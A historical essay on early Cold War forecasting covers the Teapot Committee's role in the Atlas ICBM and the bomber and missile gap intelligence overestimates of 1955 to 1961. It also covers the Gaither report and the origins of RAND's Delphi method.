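In March 1953 the board met at an air base in Alabama. The physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann, who had both helped develop the hydrogen bomb, predicted to the board that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could explode with the force of one megaton. Bernard Schriever, the officer who later ran Project Forecast, had come to the meeting to discuss a bomber. He realized that such a weapon would suit a missile, and in May he went to Princeton to check the idea with von Neumann. Twelve days later Trevor Gardner made the same trip. Gardner, a 37-year-old businessman known for being abrupt, had just become the Air Force Secretary's special assistant for research.

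The Scientific Advisory Board formed a panel on nuclear weapons with von Neumann as chairman, and in October the panel endorsed his prediction. In the same month Gardner set up the Teapot Committee and made von Neumann its chairman too. Von Neumann had helped to make the crucial forecast, led the panel that endorsed it and then led the committee that applied it to missiles. Few people had the security clearances and the knowledge to check him, but the arrangement made the Teapot Committee unlikely to challenge the forecast.

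The first outside test of the forecast came soon after the committee reported, when the United States exploded a series of hydrogen bombs in the Pacific between March and May 1954. These bombs used solid fuel, so they did not need the heavy refrigeration equipment of the 1952 device. The first was nearly three times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and its fallout contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The bombs still weighed several tons or more, but they showed that the lighter design worked. Von Neumann and Teller had been right about the weight, power and date of a missile warhead. The one that the Atlas eventually carried weighed about 1,650 pounds and had a yield of about 1.4 megatons.

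### Trading accuracy for explosive power

Gainor writes that a one-megaton bomb would be fifty times as powerful as the atomic warhead first planned for the Atlas, which implies that the earlier warhead yielded about 20,000 tons. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the bomb's power, so a bomb fifty times as powerful does the same damage about 3.7 times as far away. A miss of about 5,500 feet, or nine-tenths of a nautical mile, with the new warhead was therefore equivalent to a miss of 1,500 feet with the old one.

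The committee went further and allowed a miss of two or even three nautical miles. To do as much damage from two nautical miles away as the old standard required, a bomb would have needed more than 500 times the power of the original warhead, or over ten megatons. A one-megaton explosion at that distance would still have wrecked a city, because it can destroy ordinary houses about four miles away. It would probably not have destroyed a concrete missile silo. The new figure therefore rested on the assumption that the Air Force would aim the missiles at cities and other large, unprotected targets.

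A lighter warhead also made the whole missile lighter. The Atlas design of 1953 weighed about 150 pounds for every pound of warhead, and most of that weight was propellant. The committee expected a warhead of 1,500 pounds, half the previous figure, and this reduction eventually cut about 200,000 pounds and two engines from the missile. The looser accuracy requirement let the engineers use radio guidance from the ground without waiting for a better system. It also suited Allen's blunt nose, which slows down sooner than a slender one and so drifts farther in the wind.

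| | Convair's proposal, 1951 | Compromise, spring 1953 | Design after the committee's report | Atlas as deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead | 8,000 pounds | 3,000 pounds | 1,500 pounds | about 1,650 pounds |
| Allowed miss | 1,500 feet | 1,500 feet | 2 to 3 nautical miles | well under 1 nautical mile in tests |
| Missile weight | less than 656,000 pounds | 440,000 pounds | 240,000 pounds | over 260,000 pounds |
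| Main engines | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total thrust | 656,000 pounds | 656,000 pounds | 330,000 pounds | 387,000 pounds |

The upper limit on weight in the first column follows from the thrust, since a rocket that weighs more than its thrust cannot leave the ground. Schriever later told Congress that in 1951 an ICBM would have had to weigh a million pounds and have seven engines. Convair's design could not have lifted that much, so he probably exaggerated the improvement or had some other design in mind, though the real reduction was still very large.

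Bruno Augenstein, a physicist at RAND, reached similar conclusions in a report dated February 8, 1954, two days before the committee's. He too reduced the warhead to 1,500 pounds, and he calculated that the missile could be 40 percent smaller. Gainor gives Augenstein's new accuracy figure as 3,000 feet. *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, gives it as two to three miles. Augenstein thought that an "operational missile system of great value" was possible before 1960. He also recommended scattering and reinforcing the American launch sites so that they could survive an attack. If the Soviet Union did the same, a missile that landed two miles away would be of little use against its sites.

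The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it appears. Augenstein finished his work in November 1953 and briefed the committee in December, and the committee acknowledged RAND's help. Both reports also relied on the same expectations about hydrogen bombs. But Augenstein gave a fuller schedule and more technical detail, so anyone who doubted the committee's brief report could examine the reasoning.

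### From the report to a national priority

On March 11, 1954, a month after the committee reported, Gardner proposed spending $1.5 billion on the Atlas over five years. He wanted four missiles at two launch sites by mid-1958, at least a year and a half earlier than the committee had thought possible. On March 19, Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott ordered the program to go ahead. In May the Air Force gave the Atlas its highest development priority.

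The committee had also called for a "radical reorganization" of the work, because its members did not think Convair could manage it alone. In July the Air Force created the Western Development Division near Los Angeles and put Schriever in charge. He chose his own staff and reported directly to the head of the research command. He hired separate companies for the airframe, engines, guidance and nose cone, and later had another company build an alternative missile, the Titan. With its two stages and rigid tanks, the Titan was closer than the Atlas to what Augenstein had recommended.

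So far the missile had priority only within the Air Force. Eisenhower had asked his science advisers how the country could guard against a surprise attack, and they formed the Technological Capabilities Panel under James Killian, the president of MIT. In February 1955 the panel recommended that the National Security Council recognize the ICBM as a national effort of the highest priority. It also called for a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles, which led to the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter.

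Eisenhower acted on the ICBM recommendation in September. After that, only the president could change the missile's priority, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964). The Killian panel's influence is hard to separate from that of Gardner and Schriever, who were also lobbying the White House. But the panel's advice was probably more persuasive to the president because its sponsor did not stand to gain a new weapon for its own service.

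Even with the president's support, Schriever had to take his plans through 42 offices for review. In November 1955 the Defense Department adopted procedures, named after the Air Force budget official Hyde Gillette, that cut the number to ten. The procedures also let the missile program skip the usual approval process for new buildings, which could take eighteen months.

The money came more slowly than the September decision might suggest, and it never became entirely secure:

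| Date | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 to 1948 | $1.4 million | Convair's contract for an earlier test rocket |
| 1951 | $500,000 | First phase of Convair's Atlas study |
| March 1954 | $1.5 billion over five years | Gardner's plan for the Atlas |
| September 1956 | $1.672 billion | Schriever's first estimate for fiscal year 1958 |
| November 1956 | $1.335 billion | His reduced estimate for the same year |
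| July 1957 | $1 billion a year | Limit announced by the Secretary of Defense for all strategic missiles |
| May 1960 | About $2 billion a year | Air Force spending on ballistic missiles |

Schriever's first cost estimate for 1958 was larger than Gardner's entire five-year plan. The comparison is not quite fair, because by then Schriever's division was also developing the Titan and Thor, and Gardner had planned only for the Atlas. Still, the missile's advocates had predicted its weight much more accurately than the program's cost. By May 1960 the Air Force had committed about $7 billion to ballistic missiles.

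Gardner resigned in February 1956 over cuts to the research budget. That fall the Air Force removed 40 Atlas missiles from its plans, and in 1957 the Defense Department restricted overtime at the contractors' factories. The administration reversed its cuts only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957.

### The forecast and the finished missile

The Air Force handed the first Atlas launch complex, in California, to the Strategic Air Command on September 1, 1959. Eight days later one of the command's crews launched a missile with help from the contractors. The first full squadron, in Wyoming, followed in August 1960.

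The committee had forecast that, with proper direction and support, the program would produce a first capability between 1960 and 1962, which was slightly too cautious. Augenstein was right that the missile could be operational before 1960, but his plan included 80 launching units with their bases complete by the third quarter of 1959, when the Air Force had one complex. Gardner's date of mid-1958 was more than a year too early. Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1964 chronology gives the committee's forecast as "five to six years", which would make it almost exactly right, but GAO and Gainor both give six to eight.

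The Air Force itself called the Atlas operational as of September 1959. GAO repeated that date, but the Air Force had refused to let GAO's auditors see internal reviews of the program's progress. The missiles of 1959 stood above ground without protection, and crews had to pump liquid oxygen aboard shortly before launch. The Atlas had about 40,000 parts and was hard to maintain, and the Air Force retired it in 1965 in favor of the Minuteman, whose solid fuel could stay in the missile.

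The guidance turned out better than the committee required. In the 1959 test flights, the Atlas landed considerably closer to its target than the one nautical mile that engineers by then expected. The committee still had good reason to relax the requirement, because in 1954 nobody could promise such accuracy, and waiting for it would have held up the rest of the design.

The committee had been less decisive about the winged missiles. It recommended a simpler Snark and further work on the Navaho, mainly for its rocket engine. The Air Force canceled the Navaho in 1957 after spending about $700 million, although the engine work benefited the Atlas. The Snark was in service for only about two years.

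### Gardner and the bomber officers

Gardner had wanted a faster missile program before he appointed anyone to study it. In March 1953 he had warned about possible Soviet missiles in a magazine article. The Air Staff wanted its own Scientific Advisory Board to conduct the review, but Gardner insisted on an independent committee. He later recalled choosing members who could influence skeptical officers. The committee included scientists from Caltech, Harvard, MIT and Bell Laboratories. It gave the danger of a Soviet lead as its main reason for hurrying, although its members had very little evidence about Soviet missiles.

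Gardner chose experts who could help him win an argument inside the Air Force, as General Putt had done with the panel on research in 1949. Many of the officers who opposed him had spent their careers in bombers, and the service even gave the Atlas a bomber's designation, XB-65. Colonel John Sutherland, who worked on missile operations at headquarters, argued that missiles were simply another type of aircraft and needed no special treatment. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the nuclear bombers, called a reliable and accurate ICBM the "ultimate weapon" in 1955, but he thought that for the time being missiles would mainly help his bombers reach their targets.

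Historians disagree about how much this resistance mattered. Edmund Beard, in *Developing the ICBM*, blamed years of unnecessary delay on officers attached to their aircraft. He argued that lighter atomic bombs already seemed feasible in 1948, and that when hydrogen bombs removed one objection, the Air Staff found others. Gainor replies that Beard ignored the hydrogen bomb's much greater power, which made the looser accuracy acceptable, and that its designers did not find a workable design until 1951. He adds that many officials outside the Air Force also cared more about bombers and anti-aircraft missiles than about ICBMs.

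Gainor has the better argument for the years before 1952. Without a light hydrogen bomb, an ICBM would have been an enormous rocket with a good chance of missing its target. But the compromise of 1953 supports Beard. The Air Staff kept the old accuracy requirement after the Scientific Advisory Board had recommended relaxing it, partly to protect two other missiles. This probably delayed the Atlas by about a year.

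Part of the Air Force had commissioned a forecast it wanted, but the rest had to be persuaded to fund the missile. The generals accepted the committee's advice partly because its calculations were convincing. Gainor reports that they also feared losing the ICBM to the Army if they resisted. Thomas White, then the Vice Chief of Staff, told the Air Staff that ballistic missiles were "here to stay."

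### Ramo, Wooldridge and the systems-engineering contract

Two of the committee's members, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, had a more direct interest in its recommendations. They had recently left Hughes Aircraft to start their own company, the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation. Gardner needed a technical staff for the committee and considered RAND, MIT and Caltech, but thought they were too close to the Air Force. He gave the work to Ramo-Wooldridge, and both founders joined the committee.

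The committee then recommended a new management organization that would take over much of Convair's role. Ramo-Wooldridge became part of it and, under a January 1955 contract, took charge of systems engineering and technical direction for the ICBM. This meant setting the specifications for each part of the missile, making sure the parts worked together and supervising much larger companies.

Ramo-Wooldridge may not have been promised this role in advance. In a volume that RAND published for the fiftieth anniversary of its Air Force work, Augenstein recalled that senior officials and some members of the committee had first approached RAND. Its president, Frank Collbohm, refused because he thought the job would change RAND too much. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964) adds that Ramo-Wooldridge had asked only to provide Schriever with a technical staff, and that Schriever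 gave the company authority over the other contractors.

The conflict of interest casts more doubt on the committee's advice about management than on its forecast. Von Neumann and Teller predicted the lighter bomb, and RAND reached much the same view of the missile without taking the contract. But Ramo and Wooldridge had helped advise the Air Force against letting Convair run the program, and their company then did much of the work Convair had wanted to do. The Air Force tried to limit the problem by barring Ramo-Wooldridge from making parts for the ICBM unless an assistant secretary approved.

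Other contractors were not satisfied, because they had to share their technical knowledge with a company that might soon compete with them. They also suspected that its main investor, Thompson Products, would profit from the connection. Schriever replied in a ten-page memorandum in February 1955 that the aircraft industry wanted to escape strong Air Force control and eliminate a competitor. He was probably right about their motives, but their complaint about sharing technical knowledge was reasonable.

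In 1958 Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products, and its missile division became a separate subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories. The House Committee on Government Operations still examined the arrangement in 1959, and Representative Chet Holifield, who led its military subcommittee, promoted the idea of a nonprofit organization with no interest in selling equipment. The Air Force set up such a nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, in 1960 and gave it the systems engineering for Air Force space programs. Space Technology Laboratories kept that role on the Atlas, Titan and Minuteman missiles.

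## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955 to 1961

While Schriever's contractors were building the Atlas, American intelligence officers were estimating how many such missiles the Soviet Union would have. In February 1960 they expected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961, but the Soviet Union had only about four by then. The officers had made a similar mistake about bombers a few years earlier, using many of the same methods.

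### The bomber gap

At an air show in Moscow on July 13, 1955, American air attachés counted 28 Bisons, new jet bombers that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes how the analysts then projected Soviet production, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA booklet on the missile gap. A single factory in Moscow built all the Bisons. The analysts worked out its floor space from German aerial photographs from the Second World War and calculated how many bombers it could produce. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that output would rise along a "learning curve" as the workers gained experience, and that the Soviet Union would soon open a second factory. They arrived at about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s, and the intelligence agencies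 adopted that figure in their 1956 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE).

American targeting studies had also found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy the most important targets in the United States. The analysts were sure Soviet leaders wanted this ability, so the result of the factory calculation seemed right to them.

The Soviet Air Force may have inflated the count at the air show by flying the same planes past more than once. The historian Timothy Naftali states this as fact in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a panel discussion, and Arms Control Wonk (2012) says ten bombers passed six times. Kaplan says nobody has confirmed the story.

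A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor found better evidence in the Bison bombers' tail numbers. Photographs showed numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The economists concluded that the factory was building Bisons in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, so its forecast was about twice as high as it should have been. In the summer of 1956 the CIA's new U-2 spy plane began flying over the Soviet Union. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says the U-2's photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that almost 100 Bisons already existed.

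Congress increased the Air Force budget without waiting for the photographs. In June 1956 Senate Democrats proposed adding $1.16 billion, and Republicans offered $500 million. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson called the effort "phony," according to the news report *Extra Money Held Unnecessary* in Papers Past. Congress settled on about $900 million, mainly to build B-52s faster. The forecasts soon fell. In 1957 the agencies expected 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, but a year later they expected only 100 to 200. John Eisenhower compared the two forecasts for his father's White House staff in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

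### From bombers to missiles

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. On November 12, by Kaplan's account, the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence had changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. Analysts who believed the Soviet Union was preparing to destroy American forces could explain the missing bombers by supposing it had switched to missiles. Air Force intelligence may also have kept the number because the list of American targets had hardly changed.

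In December the agencies moved up the date by which they expected the Soviet Union to have 500 missiles, to between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In a 1968 paper included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who had worked on the estimates, called this the greatest overestimate of the period.

By 1958 the Air Force had U-2 photographs of Soviet missile factories, but nobody had seen a Soviet ICBM at an operational base. Its analysts estimated missile production as they had estimated production of Bison bombers, by measuring floor space, assuming a learning curve and adding factories that might open later.

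The CIA had good evidence about Soviet missile tests from a radar in Turkey and other sensors. By the summer of 1958 it had counted only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, had heard from friends in the Air Force that the real number was much higher. In August he and Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Air Force Secretary, took this claim to Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. An interagency committee looked for the extra tests and found none. Lanphier's sources had probably counted shorter-range missiles.

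Lanphier then pointed out that, in Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 test flights before it was ready for use. If the Soviet Union had made only six, it could not have the 100 ICBMs that the agencies were then predicting for 1959 or 1960. Lanphier thought the test count must be wrong, but over the following months Dulles and his staff decided that the forecast was wrong instead.

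In August 1959 Dulles consulted a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. Its members included the heads of the Navy's Polaris program and the Army's missile agency, an Air Force missile general, and an engineer from Space Technology Laboratories, the company that supervised the Atlas. The panel had expected the Soviet Union to have run 30 to 40 ICBM tests by then, but it had run only 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash program, but thought that as many as 400 to 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962.

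### The Gaither Committee

In April 1957, months before Sputnik, the National Security Council ordered several studies related to fallout shelters. One of them went to a panel of outside experts under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped set up RAND as an independent corporation. More than 90 people took part. Gaither fell ill in September, and Robert Sprague, who ran an electronics company, replaced him as director.

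The council asked the panel mainly to compare ways of protecting civilians from a nuclear attack, but also to consider the deterrent value of American nuclear forces and the economic effects of a major change in defense programs. The panel focused on the nuclear forces. It reasoned that preventing a war would protect civilians best, so it put bombers and missiles ahead of shelters. It also gave advice on foreign policy, intelligence and the organization of the Defense Department.

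The panel delivered its report on November 7, 1957, and the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) reprints it. The panel took its estimates of Soviet forces from the intelligence agencies. It complained that the country had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, yet warned that the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet ICBMs by 1959. The panel's experts could judge radars and shelters for themselves, but the government, their sponsor, supplied the assumed number of Soviet missiles.

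The Gaither report recommended raising the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600 by mid-1963, and of intermediate-range missiles at overseas bases from 60 to 240. It also called for about three times the six Polaris missile submarines then planned for 1965. Bombers would have to be able to take off within 7 to 22 minutes of a warning, and many would stand in hardened shelters. These and other measures would cost $19 billion over five years. Fallout shelters, better air defenses and a missile defense for cities would cost another $25 billion. Together the proposals would have raised the annual defense budget of $38 billion by an average of almost a quarter.

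President Eisenhower was doubtful about the panel's proposals. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), he asked how much of the national income Americans could be expected to give up, and whether the panel wanted government controls on the economy. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that if the United States built shelters that its allies could not match, it could "write off all of our European Allies." Eisenhower remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole program, whatever its effect on the people. He thanked the panel warmly and sent its recommendations to the departments for comment.

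In January 1958 James Killian, by then the president's science adviser, asked the National Security Council to consider whether the panel was right that SAC would be critically vulnerable in 1959 and 1960. By that time *The Washington Post* had published most of the panel's recommendations. Vice President Richard Nixon told the council that releasing the recommendations would do little harm, but that the timetable of American weakness should stay secret.

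According to the Joint Committee on Defense Production's 1976 foreword, Eisenhower did not endorse or implement the report, apart from a slight increase in defense spending. That is true of the shelters, but several of the proposals for bombers and missiles went ahead in some form. According to Kaplan, Air Force leaders welcomed the proposals to disperse the bombers and keep some in the air, partly because constant flying would wear the planes out and bring replacements sooner. They successfully resisted the hardened shelters, which would have taken money from new weapons.

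### The estimates of 1960 and 1961

On February 9, 1960, the agencies issued their next major estimate, which the Office of the Historian has published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. They calculated that Soviet planners would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to do severe damage to SAC's bases. They rejected that figure as a forecast because reaching it would require a crash program, and they saw no sign of one. They settled on 140 to 200. In a history included in Bird and Bird, CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter explain that the low end of the range was based on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two.

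The table compares the forecasts with the CIA's later count of launchers. From 1960, the agencies focused on missiles on launchers, a stricter measure than total missiles.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | End of 1961 or 1962 | 500 | 500 | No separate figure | 38 in mid-1962 |
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 4 |
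| 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 4 to 38 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | No separate figure | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | Between 50 and 200 | About 200 | About 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 4 |
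| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | Dissented | 10–25 | About 4 |

Accounts of these forecasts differ. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says that in late 1957 the CIA expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the Air Force expected 500, while Kaplan says that the two agreed. Both figures may come from one forecast, in which the Soviet Union would have 100 missiles a year or two before it had 500. Kaplan also says that in the February 1960 estimate the Army and Navy forecast 50 missiles for mid-1961, but the estimate itself gives about 140. His figure matches the August estimate.

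Sources also disagree on whether the Soviet Union had two or four ICBM launchers at the end of 1960. Its first operational ICBM base was at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the first launch pad there became operational in December 1959, a unit went on duty at a second in April 1960, and two more pads followed in July 1961. It also counts two pads at the Tyuratam test range, which eventually brought the total to six. The Arms Control Association's figure of two therefore fits the pads at Plesetsk that had crews on duty at the end of 1960. The figure of four probably includes pads that were built but not yet in service, since photo interpreters quoted by the CIA (1964) judged that four were probably complete by December 1960. But the CIA's later count is four even for mid-1960, so it may instead include the two at the test range.

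In August 1960 most of the agencies agreed that the Soviet Union had only about ten ICBMs in place. They disagreed about how many it would have later, and the evidence could not settle the question. A working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites that spring and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had detected a workforce anywhere near that size, but the U-2 had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

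Sherman Kent, who supervised the estimates, wrote in a February 1961 note that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that the agencies "would prefer to pass over it completely" and give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the threat was so serious and defense planners needed them.

A change in what the forecasts measured also confused the public argument. The early forecasts were close to worst-case estimates, which give the most an adversary could do rather than what it will probably do. In early 1959 Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many ICBMs as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the new figures showed what the Soviet Union would probably build. Democrats suspected a trick, and at a hearing that month Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick"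 had changed. Allen Dulles replied that the CIA also now had better evidence.

Eisenhower was less alarmed. In 1958 he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and Goodpaster traced it to false assumptions about factories. But the president could not cite the U-2 in public, and Senator John Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Dulles briefed Kennedy in July on Soviet missiles. The briefing probably did not reassure him, because the agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have well over 100 missiles within a year.

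### What the satellites found

On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk and another suspected missile base. The shootdown ended U-2 flights over Soviet territory. In August the CIA recovered film from its first successful CORONA satellite, which had photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were much less sharp, but the analysts needed coverage more than detail, because to show that there were few missile bases they had to look almost everywhere that one could be.

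A satellite photographed Plesetsk in December 1960. By the following summer, later missions had shown that many suspected bases either were not missile sites or were barely under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and British intelligence, had reported that spring that Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles were a bluff. Other evidence showed that the Soviet Union was testing new ICBMs. In September the Hyland panel, with mostly new members, concluded that no more than 25 launch pads were operational. On September 21 the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

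The analysts had been right about the performance of the first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, but wrong about what the Soviet leaders would do with it. The missile weighed about 500,000 pounds, almost twice as much as the Atlas. It needed a railroad and enormous launch pads, and it could not stay fueled for long. Stoertz wrote that the Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to build only a few while they developed better missiles. The American analysts saw continued testing and expected a large force to follow. The United States was deploying the awkward Atlas in quantity, which may have made a large Soviet deployment seem natural.

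Satellites let the agencies reliably count existing Soviet launchers, but the agencies still had to predict how many the Soviet leadership would order later. In the second half of the 1960s, their forecasts were too low.

### The American missile forces

Kaplan writes that in 1957 the Air Force was due to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The plans soon grew. According to Time's *Atlas at the Gap*, by 1959 the government intended to have 90 Atlas and 110 Titan missiles by mid-1963, and the Air Force was considering a proposal to add 200 more Atlases for about $2.5 billion. Eisenhower approved a smaller increase.

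| Weapon | Plan in November 1957 | Gaither panel's proposal | Plan in January 1961 | In service in 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and Titan ICBMs | 80 | 600 | About 250 | 54 |
| Minuteman ICBMs | Not yet approved | No figure | About 540 | 1,000 |
| Polaris submarines | 6 | About 18 | 19 | 41 |
| Intermediate-range missiles overseas | 60 | 240 | 105 | 0 |

In February 1961 Kennedy's new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no missile gap. When they published the story, the White House denied that he had concluded this. In March Kennedy asked Congress for ten more Polaris submarines and for factories that could build Minutemen twice as fast, though he also cut two Titan squadrons. In January 1962, four months after the agencies had corrected their estimate, McNamara's budget still asked for more Minutemen and Polaris submarines.

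The increases in Minuteman and Polaris outlasted the missile gap. The missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey were gone by 1963, and the Air Force had retired the Atlas and the first version of the Titan by 1965. Minuteman and Polaris stayed in service partly because missiles in concrete silos or on submarines could survive a surprise attack, which was useful however many missiles the Soviet Union had. The Gaither panel and Wohlstetter at RAND had been right about the value of surviving an attack.

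But protecting American forces from a surprise attack did not require 1,000 Minutemen. The number probably came partly from bargaining with the Air Force, which, according to Kaplan, had wanted several thousand ICBMs. In a White House conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded, McNamara said that "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic" people in the Pentagon had created the myth of the missile gap. Kennedy joked that he had been one of those who spread it. The JFK Library played the recording at its anniversary event.

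### Budgets and estimates

The armed services' forecasts followed their budget interests closely. In the August 1960 estimate, the Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have 700 ICBMs in mid-1963, while the Army and Navy predicted 200. A large Soviet force would justify more American bombers and ICBMs, and a small one would leave more money for the other services. According to the CIA's *Investigation of Key Aspects of Space, Missiles and Other Defense Programs*, Admiral Arleigh Burke was urging Congress to expand Polaris, and General Lyman Lemnitzer complained that the Army was modernizing too slowly. The services disagreed about bombers in the same way. In February 1960, the Air Force forecast 200 Soviet heavy bombers for mid-1964, the Army forecast 75, and the majority forecast 120.

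SAC, which would operate most of the new weapons, went further than Air Force headquarters. Its intelligence officers argued that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs showing no missiles could not refute.

The Air Force also controlled what its advisers knew about Soviet missiles. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving the National Intelligence Estimates to contractors, so RAND got its figures from the Air Force. Kaplan writes that RAND's analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 Soviet ICBMs. They did not know that some agencies expected 50. Wohlstetter's article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959) drew on this work and persuaded many people outside the government that American bombers were in danger.

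Budget interests explain much less of the error that all the agencies shared. In February 1960 the Army and Navy forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 140 ICBMs by mid-1961, and the Air Force forecast 185. The forecasts differed by 45, but even the lower one was too high by more than 130. The State Department also favored the high end of the range, though it had no missiles to buy. The CIA had none to buy either, although Kaplan notes that its analysts were eager to take over work that had belonged to the Air Force. Almost everyone, including the analysts who had disproved the bomber gap, believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike.

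The Army's and Navy's lower figures may have been partly due to luck. Kaplan reports that Keith Brewer of naval intelligence refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Brewer might well have doubted Soviet missiles too, regardless of the Navy's budget.

Stoertz argued in his 1968 paper that the estimates had "contributed" to the missile-gap crisis "but they did not cause it." He blamed the shock of the Soviet launches and the habit of publicly comparing forecasts of Soviet missiles with American plans. He pointed out that the agencies had neither made such comparisons nor published their figures. Stoertz was defending his own agency in a paper meant for its director, but he had a point about Sputnik, which would have frightened Americans even without secret forecasts. His argument is weaker for the later stages of the crisis. McElroy's three-to-one warning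 relied on intelligence forecasts, and without them Symington and Kennedy would have had much less to say about the 1960s.

### The British estimates

British intelligence analysts worked from very similar evidence to the Americans, perhaps even the same reports, but estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately. So even before there were satellite photographs, analysts did not have to conclude from the evidence that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles.

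Britain had no ICBM program, so its armed services had no ICBM budget to fight over. This fits the charge that budget interests raised the American figures. But for most of the same period, British estimates were poor for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain from Soviet territory. If greater care or a better method explained the British success with ICBMs, those estimates should have been good too.

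A more likely explanation is that the British and American analysts made different assumptions about Soviet aims. Both groups were also slow to give up an established view. The comparison cannot show how much the American assumptions came from the Air Force's interests and how much from a sincere fear of surprise attack, because many American officers had both motives.

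## The Delphi method at RAND, 1951 to 1974

By the late 1950s, researchers at RAND had spent years studying how to combine the opinions of experts. Their best-known result was the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. Olaf Helmer, a German-born mathematician, and his colleague Norman Dalkey designed it to keep a forceful speaker or a famous name from swaying the group. It gave much less protection against a belief that the whole group shared. American analysts held such a belief in the late 1950s, when they overestimated the Soviet missile force partly because nearly all of them thought that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to strike first.

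### How the method works

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, listed the faults of ordinary meetings. The person who talks most has the most influence, although talking has very little to do with knowing. Much of the discussion is irrelevant to the problem, and people feel pressure to agree. Delphi replaces the meeting with a series of questionnaires:

1. The organizers choose a panel of experts and send each of them the same questions.
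2. Each expert answers privately, for example by giving the year by which an invention has an even chance of existing.
3. The organizers work out the median, which is the middle answer, and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
4. They send these figures to the panel and ask again. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes inviting anyone outside the middle half to defend the answer or reconsider it.
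5. They pass the reasons on anonymously, and the experts answer once more. After about four rounds, the median becomes the group's forecast.

Suppose seven engineers estimate when a new jet engine will be ready, and their answers are 1970, 1972, 1975, 1975, 1980, 1990 and 2010. The median is 1975. The engineer who said 2010, the most junior person on the panel, explains anonymously that no known alloy can stand the heat. Two of the others had not thought of this and change their estimates to later dates, while the rest think the problem is easy to solve and keep their estimates.

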